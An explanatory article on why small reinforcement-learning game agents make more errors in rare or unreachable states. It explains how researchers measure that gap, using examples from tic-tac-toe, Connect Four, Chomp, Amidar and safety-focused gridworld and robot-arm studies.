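# Why small reinforcement-learning agents make more mistakes in unfamiliar game states, and when they still play well

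## What are an unfamiliar state and an unforced error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Board games and simple video games suit this method because their rules are exact and every game ends in a score. An agent learning such a game meets some positions thousands of times and most positions rarely or never. It usually plays well in the common positions. In rare or new ones, some agents lose winnable games through elementary mistakes, while others play about as well as they do in common ones.

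### States, policies and values

A state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next. In tic-tac-toe, it is the marks on the board and whose turn it is. A move (called an "action" in technical papers) takes the game from one state to another, and an episode is one complete game, from a starting state to the end. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick a move in each state. In small game-playing agents, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the board as a list of numbers and outputs a preference for each legal move.

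The value of a state is the expected result of playing on from it, which depends on who is playing. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish the value under the agent's own policy from the optimal value, which assumes best play. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the empty tic-tac-toe board has an optimal value of 0, since either side can force a draw. For an agent that never blocks a row, the same board has a value below 0 against a competent opponent.

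Visit frequency is the number of times a state occurs in the episodes an agent learned from. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted visits for AlphaZero-type agents, which learn by playing against themselves and look ahead through possible moves before choosing one. They ranked positions in Connect Four and Pentago, another line-making game, from most to least visited. In both games, frequency followed Zipf's law, falling roughly as 1 divided by the rank raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.0. At a power of exactly 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, most of the states seen in training occurred only once.

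An unfamiliar state is one that occurs rarely or never in the training episodes. A curve like Zipf's has no natural cutoff for "rarely", so researchers have to choose one. They also have to choose what counts as the same state. Tic-tac-toe has 765 different positions if rotated and mirrored boards count as one, but a network that isn't built to account for symmetry receives each version as a different input.

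### Two kinds of fixed training set, and what "small" means

"A fixed set of episodes" can mean a record of games that others have already played. The agent learns from this record without making any moves of its own, which is called offline learning. Neumann and Gros cite a 2024 chess example in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on annotated games between humans.

The phrase can also mean a limited amount of play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) gave their Connect Four agent 20 rounds of 700 games against itself, or 14,000 games in a training run. The limit can also be on the number of levels rather than the number of games. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on four versions of a small grid that differed in starting square and background colour, and the agents played each version many times. An agent that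 plays during training can try a doubtful move and see it fail, but an agent that learns from a finished record has no data on what follows a move that nobody in the record tried.

"Small" refers both to the agent and to the game. A small agent is a network researchers can train on a single machine, and a small game is one they can solve or control in every detail. Connect Four, with 4,531,985,219,092 positions, is near the upper end of what they can solve. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory to work out whether each position is won, drawn or lost. The resulting table takes up 89.6 GB. A table or solver like this serves as an oracle that gives the true value of any state, including those the agent has never met. Small video games seldom have an oracle, but a researcher with a purpose-built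 simulator can place the player and its enemies anywhere and watch what the agent does.

### On the path, off the path and out of reach

Witty and colleagues divide the states in which a trained agent could be tested into three kinds, based on how the agent could reach them. On-path states (their term is "on-policy") are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability, α, when it follows its own policy from the start. Off-path states are those that some other policy would reach with probability above α, but the agent's own policy does not. Unreachable states are valid game states that no policy reaches from the start, so only an experimenter can set them up.

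Witty and colleagues illustrate these states with a gridworld, a board of squares where the agent starts from a fixed square and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. The squares on its usual route to the goal are on-path, and those it would have crossed if it had turned differently are off-path. The upper left corner is unreachable because the agent cannot climb that steeply from its starting square, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal and collect the full reward. They then applied the same division to the video game Amidar.

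The rules must still determine what happens next in an unreachable state, so a screen of random pixels does not qualify. In a two-player game, a state is reachable if some sequence of legal moves by the agent and its opponent leads to it. A tic-tac-toe position that follows a corner opening is therefore reachable, even if no opponent opened in a corner during training. A board with two Os and no X is unreachable, although it is easy to say how O should continue.

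Witty and colleagues name a standard of performance for each class of state: repetition for on-path states, interpolation for off-path states and extrapolation for unreachable ones. To meet any of these standards, an agent must estimate values close to the results it goes on to get, and those results must be close to the optimal values, throughout the class. They noted in 2018 that much of the literature tested only repetition, the weakest of the three, because agents were scored in the environment where they had trained.

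An agent may have visited many off-path states during training, even though its finished policy avoids them, so these states are not necessarily unfamiliar. Agents make exploratory moves while they train, and Kong and colleagues deliberately added randomness to their self-play games to encourage this. Witty and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that stores a separate number for every state and move. Given enough exploration, it could visit every reachable state and play all of them perfectly, but most observers would still say that it had not generalised at all. An outsider who cannot inspect the training episodes can rule out memory as the explanation of good play only when the state is unreachable.

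Definitions of "reachable" also vary a little. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a starting state used in training has any chance of leading to it, with no threshold α. A grid with a new background colour is unreachable even under this broad definition, because no action changes the colour.

### The size of an error

Write V(s) for the optimal value of a state s, and V(s, m) for the optimal value once the player to move has made the move m, both seen from that player's side. The size of the error is

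error(s, m) = V(s) − V(s, m).

V(s) is defined as the highest V(s, m) of any legal move, so the error is never negative, and it is zero for every best move. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the error can only be 0, 1 or 2. All three are possible on the first move of Connect Four. Böck's counts show that one of the seven openings keeps the first player's win (error 0), two lead to a draw (error 1) and four lose (error 2).

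In a lost position every move leads to a loss, so V(s) and V(s, m) are both −1 for every move m, and the error is zero. If the player made an error, it was on an earlier move. Because forced losses don't count, the error is called an "unforced error", a term from tennis and other sports for a point that a player loses through their own fault rather than the opponent's pressure. Papers on game-playing agents more often use "mistake", "blunder" or "suboptimal move".

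The formula measures the error in one move, assuming best play afterwards. Witty and colleagues instead measure the optimal value of a state minus its value under the agent's own policy, which includes every error the agent will make from that state to the end of the game. Against a perfect opponent, the errors in single moves add up to this difference, because only the agent's own errors can lower its prospects. A fallible opponent may make a mistake that restores what the agent lost, and then the final score doesn't show the agent's error.

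Published error rates also depend on the scale used to score positions. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a paper on solving games, scores Connect Four by win, draw and loss alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a solver that also counts the distance to the end, so it ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. Kong and colleagues use the same solver, and one game they print in full shows the difference. Their agent, playing both sides, opened in a losing column. Two moves later the first player, already lost, chose a move that allowed a quicker defeat than necessary, and the second player answered with a move that still won, but more slowly than it could have. The solver counts all three moves as errors, while on the win–draw–loss scale only the opening is an error, of size 2.

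Lost positions also complicate the calculation of an error rate. Kong and colleagues trained agents on Chomp too, a game in which a move removes one square of a rectangle together with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the poisoned corner loses. They define no best move in a lost Chomp position and leave such positions unscored. On the 10 × 11 board, their standard agent faced 1,505 positions over 60 games against itself, of which 484 were lost. In the other 1,021, it found a best move 484 times and erred 537 times. The two counts of 484 match because each correct move in Chomp gives the opponent a lost position. Excluding lost positions gives an error rate of 53%, while counting them as positions played without error gives 36%.

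### A tic-tac-toe agent with one habit

Suppose an agent always moves second in tic-tac-toe, playing O, and in every training game X opened in the centre. The agent has learned to reply in a corner, which is correct because any corner lets O force a draw, while a reply in the middle of a side loses to best play. Now X opens somewhere else, and the agent still takes a free corner at random.

After a corner opening, only a reply in the centre secures a draw. Suppose X takes the top left corner and the agent takes the top right. X takes the bottom left, which threatens to complete the left-hand column, so the agent has to block. X then takes the bottom right, threatening both the bottom row and a diagonal, and the agent can stop only one. Replying in either of the other two corners also loses, so the agent's habit of taking a corner always loses against best play. The agent made only one error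 in this game, its first move. It had to block on its second, and no later move could have changed the result.

An edge opening, in the middle of a side, is more forgiving for O. If X starts in the middle of the top row, O can still draw by replying in either top corner, but a reply in either bottom corner loses.

| X opens in | Replies that hold the draw | Error rate of a random corner reply |
|---|---|---|
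| the centre | any corner | 0 |
| a corner | the centre only | 1 |
| an edge | the centre, the two corners beside X, the opposite edge | 1/2 |

Every error here has size 1 because it turns a draw into a loss. If the eight unfamiliar openings are equally likely, the agent's error rate is 3/4 in unfamiliar states and 0 in familiar ones. The gap is the unfamiliar rate minus the familiar rate, so it is also 3/4. If the unfamiliar openings were all corners, the gap would be 1. An agent is brittle if its error rate rises sharply in unfamiliar states, as it does here, and robust if the rate stays close to the familiar level.

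The same games could also have produced a robust agent, one that takes the centre if it is free and a corner otherwise. This rule makes no error against any of the nine openings. In training, the centre was never free on the agent's first turn, so both rules gave the same replies, and the two agents could not have been distinguished by their scores in those games.

Robustness in this sense is about how much the error rate changes between familiar and unfamiliar states, not how high it is, so an agent that errs in a third of both is robust but plays badly. A gap between the two rates can also arise because some states are harder than others, rather than from lack of practice. For example, a player that replies on a random free square has learned nothing, so no opening is more familiar to it than another. It still errs half the time after a centre or an edge opening and seven times in eight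 after a corner opening, because corner openings are harder to answer. Its average error rate over the eight openings outside the centre is 11/16, which is 3/16 higher than its rate after a centre opening. Any fair estimate of a gap therefore has to allow for how difficult the states are.

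## How can the gap be measured?

The gap is the agent's error rate in unfamiliar states minus its error rate in familiar ones. To measure it, a researcher needs a sample of each kind of state and an oracle that marks the agent's move in each state as right or wrong. The result depends heavily on where the states come from and what counts as a wrong move.

### Collecting the two samples

Familiar states usually come from the agent's own games. After training, the agent plays against itself or a fixed opponent, with learning switched off, and the researcher records every position in which it has to move. Kong and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times from different random starting points, known as seeds, and recorded a total of 60 games for each kind. These positions are on-path, but they may not be familiar, because earlier versions of the agent produced most of the training games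 and may have played differently. If the training record still exists, the researcher can check by counting how often each position appears in it.

For their unfamiliar sample, Kong and colleagues used positions reached by a series of random legal moves. This method is easy and works in any game with known rules, but a short series often leads to familiar positions. Connect Four has only 49 positions after two moves, and an agent trained on 14,000 games has probably seen them all. A long series tends to produce positions that no sensible player would reach. In either case, researchers should check the positions against the training record and drop any that occur there often.

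Witty and colleagues stayed closer to ordinary play. They let an agent play Amidar for between 100 and 900 steps, forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, and then gave back control. They also started the agent from states that other players had reached. Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over at nine points in 75 of the longer recordings. In another test, it took over partway through the games of other trained agents. Two agents with similar training may play alike, and then states from one are not off-path for the other. Witty and colleagues picked agents they expected to differ, but they warn that the difference can be hard to measure.

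Witty and colleagues created unreachable states by editing the game. In their Amidar simulator, they could remove enemies, shift an enemy along its track, add a line segment, fill in some segments, or change the player's starting position. Only one feature changes at a time, so a drop in performance points to that feature as the cause. The cause is harder to find after a series of random moves, because many features differ at once.

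### Counting the errors

The oracle then labels the agent's move in each state, which gives an error rate for each sample. Besides the gap, researchers can report the ratio of the unfamiliar rate to the familiar one.

Kong and colleagues trained their standard Connect Four agent through self-play with tree search, following the AlphaZero method. The agent chose one of the oracle's best moves on 1,700 of 2,165 turns in its own games (78.5%) and in 33 of 56 random positions (58.9%). Its error rate rose from 21.5% to 41.1%, a gap of 19.6 percentage points and a ratio of 1.9.

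The sample of 56 random positions is too small to measure the gap precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for the agent's true match rate in such positions runs from about 46% to 72%. Its error rate there could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 54%, and the gap anywhere from 7 to 33 points. The agent very probably did worse in random positions, but these figures don't show how much worse. About 370 positions would narrow the interval to 5 points on either side, and a complete table of values like Böck's makes it easy to label that many.

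### Agents trained with the oracle's labels

Kong and colleagues ran the same comparison on 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 Chomp boards. Their oracle gives each position its Grundy number, the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that no position one move away has. If a position's number is 0, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, the best moves are those that leave the opponent in a position whose number is 0.

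They also tested two changes to the standard agent. One, for Chomp only, gave the network the last three boards as input rather than just the current one. The other, which they call AZAL (AlphaZero Auxiliary Loss), used the oracle during training. Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, and AZAL adds a term to it for each labelled position s:

auxiliary loss = − Σ q(m) log p(m), summed over the legal moves m.

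Here p(m) is the probability the network gives to move m, and q(m) is the target probability for that move. The target divides nearly all the probability equally among the oracle's best moves, so the term is small when the network gives those moves high probability. The labelled positions come from the agent's own self-play games, so AZAL corrects the agent only in positions it already reaches. The tree search doesn't use the oracle.

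| Game | Agent | Errors in own games | Errors in random positions | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 465 of 2,165 (21.5%) | 23 of 56 (41.1%) | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Connect Four | AZAL | 325 of 2,153 (15.1%) | 13 of 56 (23.2%) | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | standard | 313 of 800 (39.1%) | 17 of 34 (50.0%) | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | three boards | 291 of 563 (51.7%) | 28 of 34 (82.4%) | 30.7 | 1.6 |
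| Chomp 9 × 10 | AZAL | 58 of 1,123 (5.2%) | 0 of 34 (0%) | −5.2 | 0 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | standard | 537 of 1,021 (52.6%) | 21 of 35 (60.0%) | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | three boards | 368 of 685 (53.7%) | 25 of 35 (71.4%) | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | AZAL | 0 of 793 (0%) | 6 of 35 (17.1%) | 17.1 | undefined |

Seven of the eight gaps are positive, but with so few random positions, only four are clearly larger than chance would produce: the standard agent's in Connect Four, those of both three-board agents (only barely for the one on the larger board), and AZAL's on the larger Chomp board.

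AZAL's gap disappears on the 9 × 10 board, where the agent made a few errors in its own games and none in 34 random positions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent with a 5% error rate everywhere would make no errors in 34 independent positions about one time in six.

On the 10 × 11 board, AZAL played its own games perfectly but erred in 6 of 35 random positions. In its own games, the first player always left the second player in a lost position, so all 793 scored moves were the first player's. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may have made the agent brittle, because it never leads to many of the positions that random moves produce. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that flawless play in an agent's own games is weak evidence of how well it plays elsewhere.

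The gap and the ratio can rank agents differently. The three-board agent on the smaller Chomp board has a larger gap than the standard Connect Four agent (30.7 points against 19.6) but a smaller ratio (1.6 against 1.9). The ratio can't grow much when the error rate in familiar states is already high, and it can become very large when that rate is near zero. Both are easier to interpret next to the raw counts.

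### Slow wins and costly mistakes

The Connect Four oracle counts slower wins and quicker losses as misses, so it can give a higher error rate than the win–draw–loss scale. In the printed game described earlier, it marked 8 of the standard agent's 39 moves as misses (21%). Only five of those eight changed the result expected from best play, so the error rate on the win–draw–loss scale is 5 in 39 (13%). Excluding the 13 positions that were already lost for the player to move raises it to 5 in 26 (19%).

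The published totals don't separate the two kinds of miss, so some of the 41.1% may be slow wins and quick losses. These misses are possible only in positions that are already won or lost, so they will distort the gap if one sample contains more of those positions than the other. Chomp doesn't have this problem because it has no draws and its oracle ignores game length, so every miss turns a win into a loss.

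Averaging the size of the errors gives a serious mistake more weight than a minor one, which a simple count does not. In the standard agent's printed Connect Four game, one of the five errors turned a win into a loss (size 2) and the other four had size 1, so the average error was 6/39, or 0.15 per move. In AZAL's printed game, the oracle marked only 3 of 42 moves as errors, but their sizes added up to 4, or 0.10 per move. AZAL made three-fifths as many errors as the standard agent, but their total size was two-thirds as large. Two games are too few to compare the agents, but they show that the gap can look different when measured by the number of errors than by their size.

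The severity of mistakes also matters in games without an oracle. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids containing a goal and one square of lava. On new grids, they treated running out of time as a harmless failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe, and they reported catastrophes separately from solved grids. Their standard agent still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. The separate results also showed a trade-off that a single success rate would have hidden. Adding a second network that blocked moves it classified as dangerous reduced the number of catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent also solved fewer new grids than the standard one, possibly because the second network blocked too many moves.

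### Allowing for difficulty

The random player from the tic-tac-toe example provides a simple baseline for difficulty. Its chance of an error in state s is

b(s) = 1 − (number of best moves) / (number of legal moves).

In the standard agent's printed Connect Four game, b(s) is zero in 10 of the 39 positions. The agent could not make a mistake in these because every legal move was equally good or only one column was still open. It made mistakes in 8 of the other 29 positions, or 28%. If positions where no mistake is possible are rarer among random positions, the error rate will rise even for an agent that plays equally well everywhere.

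One way to correct for difficulty is to average b(s) over each sample and subtract the random player's gap from the agent's. For the corner-playing agent in tic-tac-toe, this leaves a gap of 3/4 − 3/16 = 9/16 that this measure of difficulty cannot explain. Kong and colleagues' totals don't include a random-player baseline.

A random player's results are a crude measure of how difficult a game state is. If a Connect Four player has only one winning move, a random player will usually miss it, but almost any trained agent would find it. Rarer states can also be easier to solve, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four.

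If the budget allows, a better comparison is with an agent trained on the unfamiliar states. Witty and colleagues trained one such benchmark agent for each of their five edits to Amidar. The table gives each benchmark agent's reward as a percentage of what the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game.

| Edit to the game | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |
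| Some segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

If the ordinary agent earned 60% on boards with filled segments, its shortfall should be measured from 77% rather than 100%. The benchmark for removed enemies is oddly low, since removing enemies ought to make the game easier. Whatever the reason, it is too low to be a good basis for measuring a shortfall.

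### Repeated positions and few agents

A confidence interval based on the number of moves is valid only if the moves are independent. However, moves from the same game are related, and some positions recur in every game. The standard Chomp agents of Kong and colleagues erred on the first move of all 60 games on each board, so 60 of the 313 errors on the 9 × 10 board come from a single position. Leaving out the opening move lowers the familiar error rate from 39% to 34% and raises the gap from 11 percentage points to 16. The full board is also the most familiar position, so frequent practice did not prevent this error.

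Statisticians allow for related observations with an effective sample size. If n moves come from games of about k moves each, and two moves from the same game have a correlation ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A sample of 2,165 moves, with 36 moves per game and a correlation of only 0.05, carries about as much information as 790 independent moves. A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by taking one position from each game, or by recalculating the gap many times on random selections of whole games. Counting each distinct position once gives another useful figure, but it measures something different, because a position that comes up in every game then counts no more than one that comes up once.

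The number of trained agents also matters, because agents can differ from seed to seed. Thousands of positions played by three agents are still a sample of only three for judging the training method. Researchers can control for this by training more agents, calculating a gap for each one and reporting the spread. Kong and colleagues split 56 random Connect Four positions among three seeds. With only about 19 positions each, three equally good agents would show quite different match rates by chance alone.

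### What an average score hides

Many studies report only the average return (the mean score or reward per episode), which can hide an agent's mistakes when its opponent also makes them. In the standard Connect Four agent's self-play games, 814 positions were already lost for the player to move, yet that player won from 117 of them (14%). For AZAL, which made fewer errors overall, the figure was higher, at 150 of 863 (17%). Labelling every move or playing each position out against a perfect opponent avoids this problem.

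Average return also depends on how much reward is available. If an agent starts in a state from which nobody can earn anything, a perfect agent and a hopeless one both score zero. For agents that estimate values, Witty and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no oracle:

value estimate error = the agent's estimate of a state's value − the return it goes on to get.

A large positive error means that the agent predicted a much better result than it got. The error shows whether the agent's predictions still fit its play in unfamiliar states. It differs from an unforced error because an agent can accurately predict its own bad result.

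### Scoring how unfamiliar a state is

Scoring how unfamiliar each state is would show whether errors grow as states become stranger, which a simple split into familiar and unfamiliar can't show. The most direct score is the number of times the agent visited a state during training, and in a small board game this count is exact. But every unvisited state scores zero, whether it differs from a common state by a single irrelevant mark or is unlike anything in training.

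A density model measures the gap by fitting a probability distribution to the training states and treating improbable states as unfamiliar. A simpler method measures the distance from a new state to the nearest training state. Both methods depend on how states are encoded as numbers. For example, moving one piece on a board changes only a few of those numbers, but it can turn a win into a loss.

Witty and colleagues measured distance inside the network instead, by comparing the activity of its last layer on new and old states. The edited boards on which their agent did worst, with filled segments or a different starting place, were also farthest from the training states. They point out that a network could fail in the opposite way, by treating two states as alike when they differ in something important; distance would not predict that kind of failure.

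Disagreement among agents is another possible sign. Researchers train an ensemble, a group of agents that differ only in their random starting points, and compare their answers. The agents should agree where they had plenty of training experience, but may each guess differently elsewhere. In one new grid, one of the nine agents trained by Kenton and colleagues gave its highest rating to a step left into lava, but that step did not have the highest average rating across all nine.

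Kenton and colleagues then tested whether disagreement could predict failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. They simplified it so that lava was the only danger, and trained five agents on the same levels. Each agent estimated the value of the current state. An alarm combined the mean of the five estimates (μ) with their standard deviation (σ), which measures how far apart they are:

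U = αμ + βσ.

The weights α and β are fixed in advance, and the alarm sounds when U passes a threshold. On 1,000 new levels, including σ, the disagreement term, improved predictions of a fall into lava on the next step when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when the alarm had to predict a fall ten steps ahead. A warning one step before the fall usually comes too late to act on. According to a summary by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the player can't change course in the air. The mistake is the decision to jump, several steps before the fall, and σ was least useful for predicting falls that far ahead.

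Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Can you trust your Agent?*, using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under its training conditions. They then changed one thing at a time, making the box bigger or heavier, setting it in motion, placing it near the edge of the table, or replacing it with a sphere. Three detectors scored how unfamiliar each step was. One used the distance to the nearest training state, another used errors in predicting a sequence of states, and the third used errors in predicting the next state from the current state and action.

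All three detectors were good at detecting changes to the environment, with an average AUROC of about 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a step from a changed environment as more unusual than a step from the original, and guessing would score 0.5.

The detectors were much worse at predicting danger, which Haider and colleagues defined as dropping the box on the floor, or on the table from a height of more than 10 cm. For each dangerous drop, the researchers replayed the episode and stopped the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as a success only if it came while stopping the arm could still prevent the drop. Averaged over the five changes, the detectors raised an alarm in time for 52%, 55% and 65% of the dangerous drops. They also raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the episodes without a dangerous drop.

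The success rates slightly understate how well the detectors performed. They match the published counts only if the 47 drops that no alarm could have prevented, out of 198 in total, count as misses. Among the 151 preventable drops, the rates of timely warning would be about 60%, 72% and 81%. This correction doesn't affect the false alarms, which are so common because unfamiliar conditions often did no harm. With the box near the edge of the table, for example, the arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. Researchers can use a familiarity score to sort states into groups for testing, but they still need to count the errors within each group.

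### Test environments with a known best policy

Outside solved games, researchers can build a test environment around a best policy that they have chosen beforehand. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate such tasks automatically. A state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and so is an action. A fixed, randomly generated network defines the best action in every state, and the agent earns reward for coming close to it. With N numbers in each action, the similarity between the agent's action a and the best action a* is

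similarity = 1 − (1/N) Σ |a(i) − a*(i)|.

This method measures the agent's shortfall at every step without a solver. It also measures exactly how unfamiliar a state is. All training states lie inside a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension for each number in the state. The best policy is also defined outside the cube, so researchers can test the agent in shells farther and farther from it.

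Pleiss and colleagues trained agents with three common learning methods and tested them in 50,000 states. Performance fell by an average of 1.38% in the nearest shell and 5.10% in the farthest, where the cube was expanded to nearly twice its original width. Agents that did better inside the cube tended to lose more outside it (correlation 0.66).

These losses look small partly because of the scale. Inside the cube, an agent that ignores the state and always chooses the middle action has an average similarity of 0.75. An agent whose similarity falls 5% from 0.95 therefore loses about a quarter of its advantage over that trivial policy. Pleiss and colleagues also warn that the best actions may reach their limits far outside the cube, which complicates comparisons between agents whose actions stop at the same limits. They present these runs mainly as a check that the environments work as intended.

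Like the edited states in Amidar, states outside the cube can't occur in any training episode. The environments are less useful for studying states that are merely rare, because their rules are designed to keep states from clustering, whereas in Connect Four a few positions account for a large share of all visits.

### Certificates of generalization

Sometimes there is no oracle for every state, but there are examples of good play. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes learning a measure of progress from such examples and counting how often another agent departs from it. The method applies to families of tasks in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and the start or the goal shifts in a regular way from one task to the next. In one family, a car must drive around an obstacle, and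 its start and goal both move one unit to the left with each new task.

The measure, called a certificate, gives a number to each state in each task. Along the example routes, the number must be zero or more in every safe state and must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the goal. It must also fall from one task to the next and be negative in every unsafe state. A number that starts at C and falls by at least ε at each step can stay at or above zero for at most C/ε steps, so a route that meets these conditions must reach the goal. The route can't pass through an unsafe state on the way, because the number would be negative there.

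Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate such a certificate from examples of a few tasks. They then run other agents on new tasks from the same family and calculate the percentage of states in which each agent violates the conditions. In their experiments, agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Unlike a success rate, the violations also show where on the route an agent went wrong.

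The mathematical guarantee covers only the example routes, and only if the certificate meets every condition on them, so it doesn't extend to another agent on a new task. A violation isn't necessarily an unforced error, because an agent may break the rule of steady progress by taking a harmless detour and still reach the goal. A single fatal move can also add many violations to the total, because every step after an agent enters an unsafe state counts as one.

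## Do errors rise as states become rarer?

Neumann and Gros (2024, revised 2025) also used their visit counts to compare their AlphaZero agents' errors in common and rare positions. In Connect Four, the agents predicted the result less accurately as positions became rarer, but it is less clear that their moves also got worse. In Oware, errors didn't simply rise with rarity.

The agents played Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. Each agent uses a plain neural network with three hidden layers, the layers of artificial neurons between input and output. The width of these layers varies between agents. Before every move, the agent runs 300 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible lines of play. The network receives only the current position, so two games that reach the same position through different sequences of moves count as two visits to one state.

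### Why games have so many rare positions

Neumann and Gros derive a law like Zipf's, with frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, from the way games branch. Suppose the players choose at random among seven moves on every turn, and no position can arise in two different ways. The positions after each turn are then equally common:

| Turn | Positions | Ranks | How often each one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
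| 1 | 7 | 1–7 | 1 game in 7 |
| 2 | 49 | 8–56 | 1 game in 49 |
| 3 | 343 | 57–399 | 1 game in 343 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 400–2,800 | 1 game in 2,401 |

If each turn offers b moves, turn t has b^t positions, and each occurs in 1/b^t of games. The earlier turns contain (b^t − b)/(b − 1) positions, so the ranks at turn t grow roughly in proportion to b^t. Frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1/rank, which is Zipf's law with α = 1. The match is approximate because frequency falls in steps, one for each turn.

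The rules of real games smooth out the steps. Even random play in Connect Four and Pentago gives a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the agents' learned preferences smooth it further. The exponent hardly depends on the agent, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less among networks of different sizes playing the same game.

Human games follow the same law. *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings* (Blasius and Tönjes, 2007) reports it in a database of chess games and shows that it doesn't depend on exactly how players divide their choices among the available moves. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports the same pattern for openings in Go. A long tail of rare positions is therefore normal in branching games, whether people or agents are playing.

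How an agent selects moves can still change the shape of the curve. AlphaZero agents choose partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they depart from the move their search ranks highest. At the lowest temperatures Neumann and Gros tried, the agents replayed a few games so often that those games accounted for 75% to 90% of all positions visited. A test at such a setting provides little evidence of how an agent plays in rare positions.

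### Worse predictions in Connect Four

An AlphaZero network outputs a number v between −1 and 1, its prediction of the result for the player to move. The error in this prediction is the value loss:

value loss = (z − v)²,

where z is the result on the win–draw–loss scale. If the position is won, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01, and a prediction of 0 has a loss of 1.

Neumann and Gros first took z from the agents' own training games. The average loss rose steadily with rank, so the agents predicted results best in the positions they saw most. But the result of a self-play game is an unreliable label, because a player in a winning position may later make a mistake and fail to win, so Neumann and Gros repeated the measurement with optimal values from a solver. The loss still tended to rise with rank. Larger networks came closer to the true values but showed the same trend.

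Difficulty, measured by how long a solver needs, can't explain why the agents make more errors in rarer positions, since it would produce the opposite trend. The solver uses alpha-beta pruning, a search that skips lines of play that can't affect the answer, and the time it needed fell steeply as positions became rarer. Common Connect Four positions come early in the game and have a huge number of possible continuations, while rare ones usually come later, with fewer moves left to check. Neumann and Gros said in their presentation of the work that the agents were most accurate on the hardest positions.

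Late positions that are easy for a solver may still be hard for the network. A solver works through the continuations, but the network makes each prediction in a single pass over the current board. A late position may depend on one disc in one column, which a search can check quickly but the network can easily miss. In Connect Four, this explanation can't be separated from lack of practice, because rank and turn number rise together.

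The error also rises smoothly as positions become rarer. Neumann and Gros compare their results with a theory of large language models, which assumes that a network learns separate tasks one at a time, starting with the most frequent. This would produce a sharp boundary between low and high loss. They suggest that no such boundary appears because positions are not separate tasks, and what a network learns in one position helps it in similar ones.

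The curve also leaves out the rarest states, which matter most to this question. Neumann and Gros excluded the many positions that occurred only once in their data, because a single visit gives only a poor estimate of a position's true frequency. Positions that never occurred are missing too, so the curve covers only common to fairly rare positions.

### Do worse predictions lead to worse moves?

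A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* gives the example of a network whose values are all wrong by the same amount, but which still ranks the moves correctly and plays perfectly. A small error can also lose a game. If a network rates a winning move at 0.50 and a losing one at 0.51, a tiny change in either prediction can switch the move it chooses and so the result.

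Tree search weakens the link further. In a position with few moves left, 300 steps of search may reach the end of the game along most lines of play, so the agent can find the best move even if the network's prediction is poor. Rare Connect Four positions tend to come late in the game, so search may correct many of the errors there. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* offers evidence that search can compensate for less accurate values. A simpler training method produced more accurate values than AlphaZero did, but agents that used those values to look one move ahead were only competitive with agents that used tree search.

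Neumann and Gros defend value loss as a measure because AlphaZero's search relies mainly on predicted values to decide which moves to explore. They argue that the agent would play almost at random if random numbers replaced those values. In their Connect Four experiments, larger networks both predicted values better and won more games, which also suggests that value prediction and winning are related.

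A direct test would plot the rate of wrong moves against rank. Neumann and Gros could have done this, because they used the solver to calculate how likely several Connect Four agents were to choose a best move, but they reported the results by temperature rather than by rank. The evidence on moves in Connect Four therefore comes mainly from comparisons between two groups of positions. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, the standard agent made mistakes nearly twice as often in random positions as in its own games.

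### Frequent endings in Oware

In Connect Four, players fill the board, and the number of possible positions grows for most of the game. In Oware and Checkers, players capture pieces until few remain, so games that began differently often end in the same positions. Neumann and Gros point out that two kings can stand on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. Some late positions are therefore among the most common in training.

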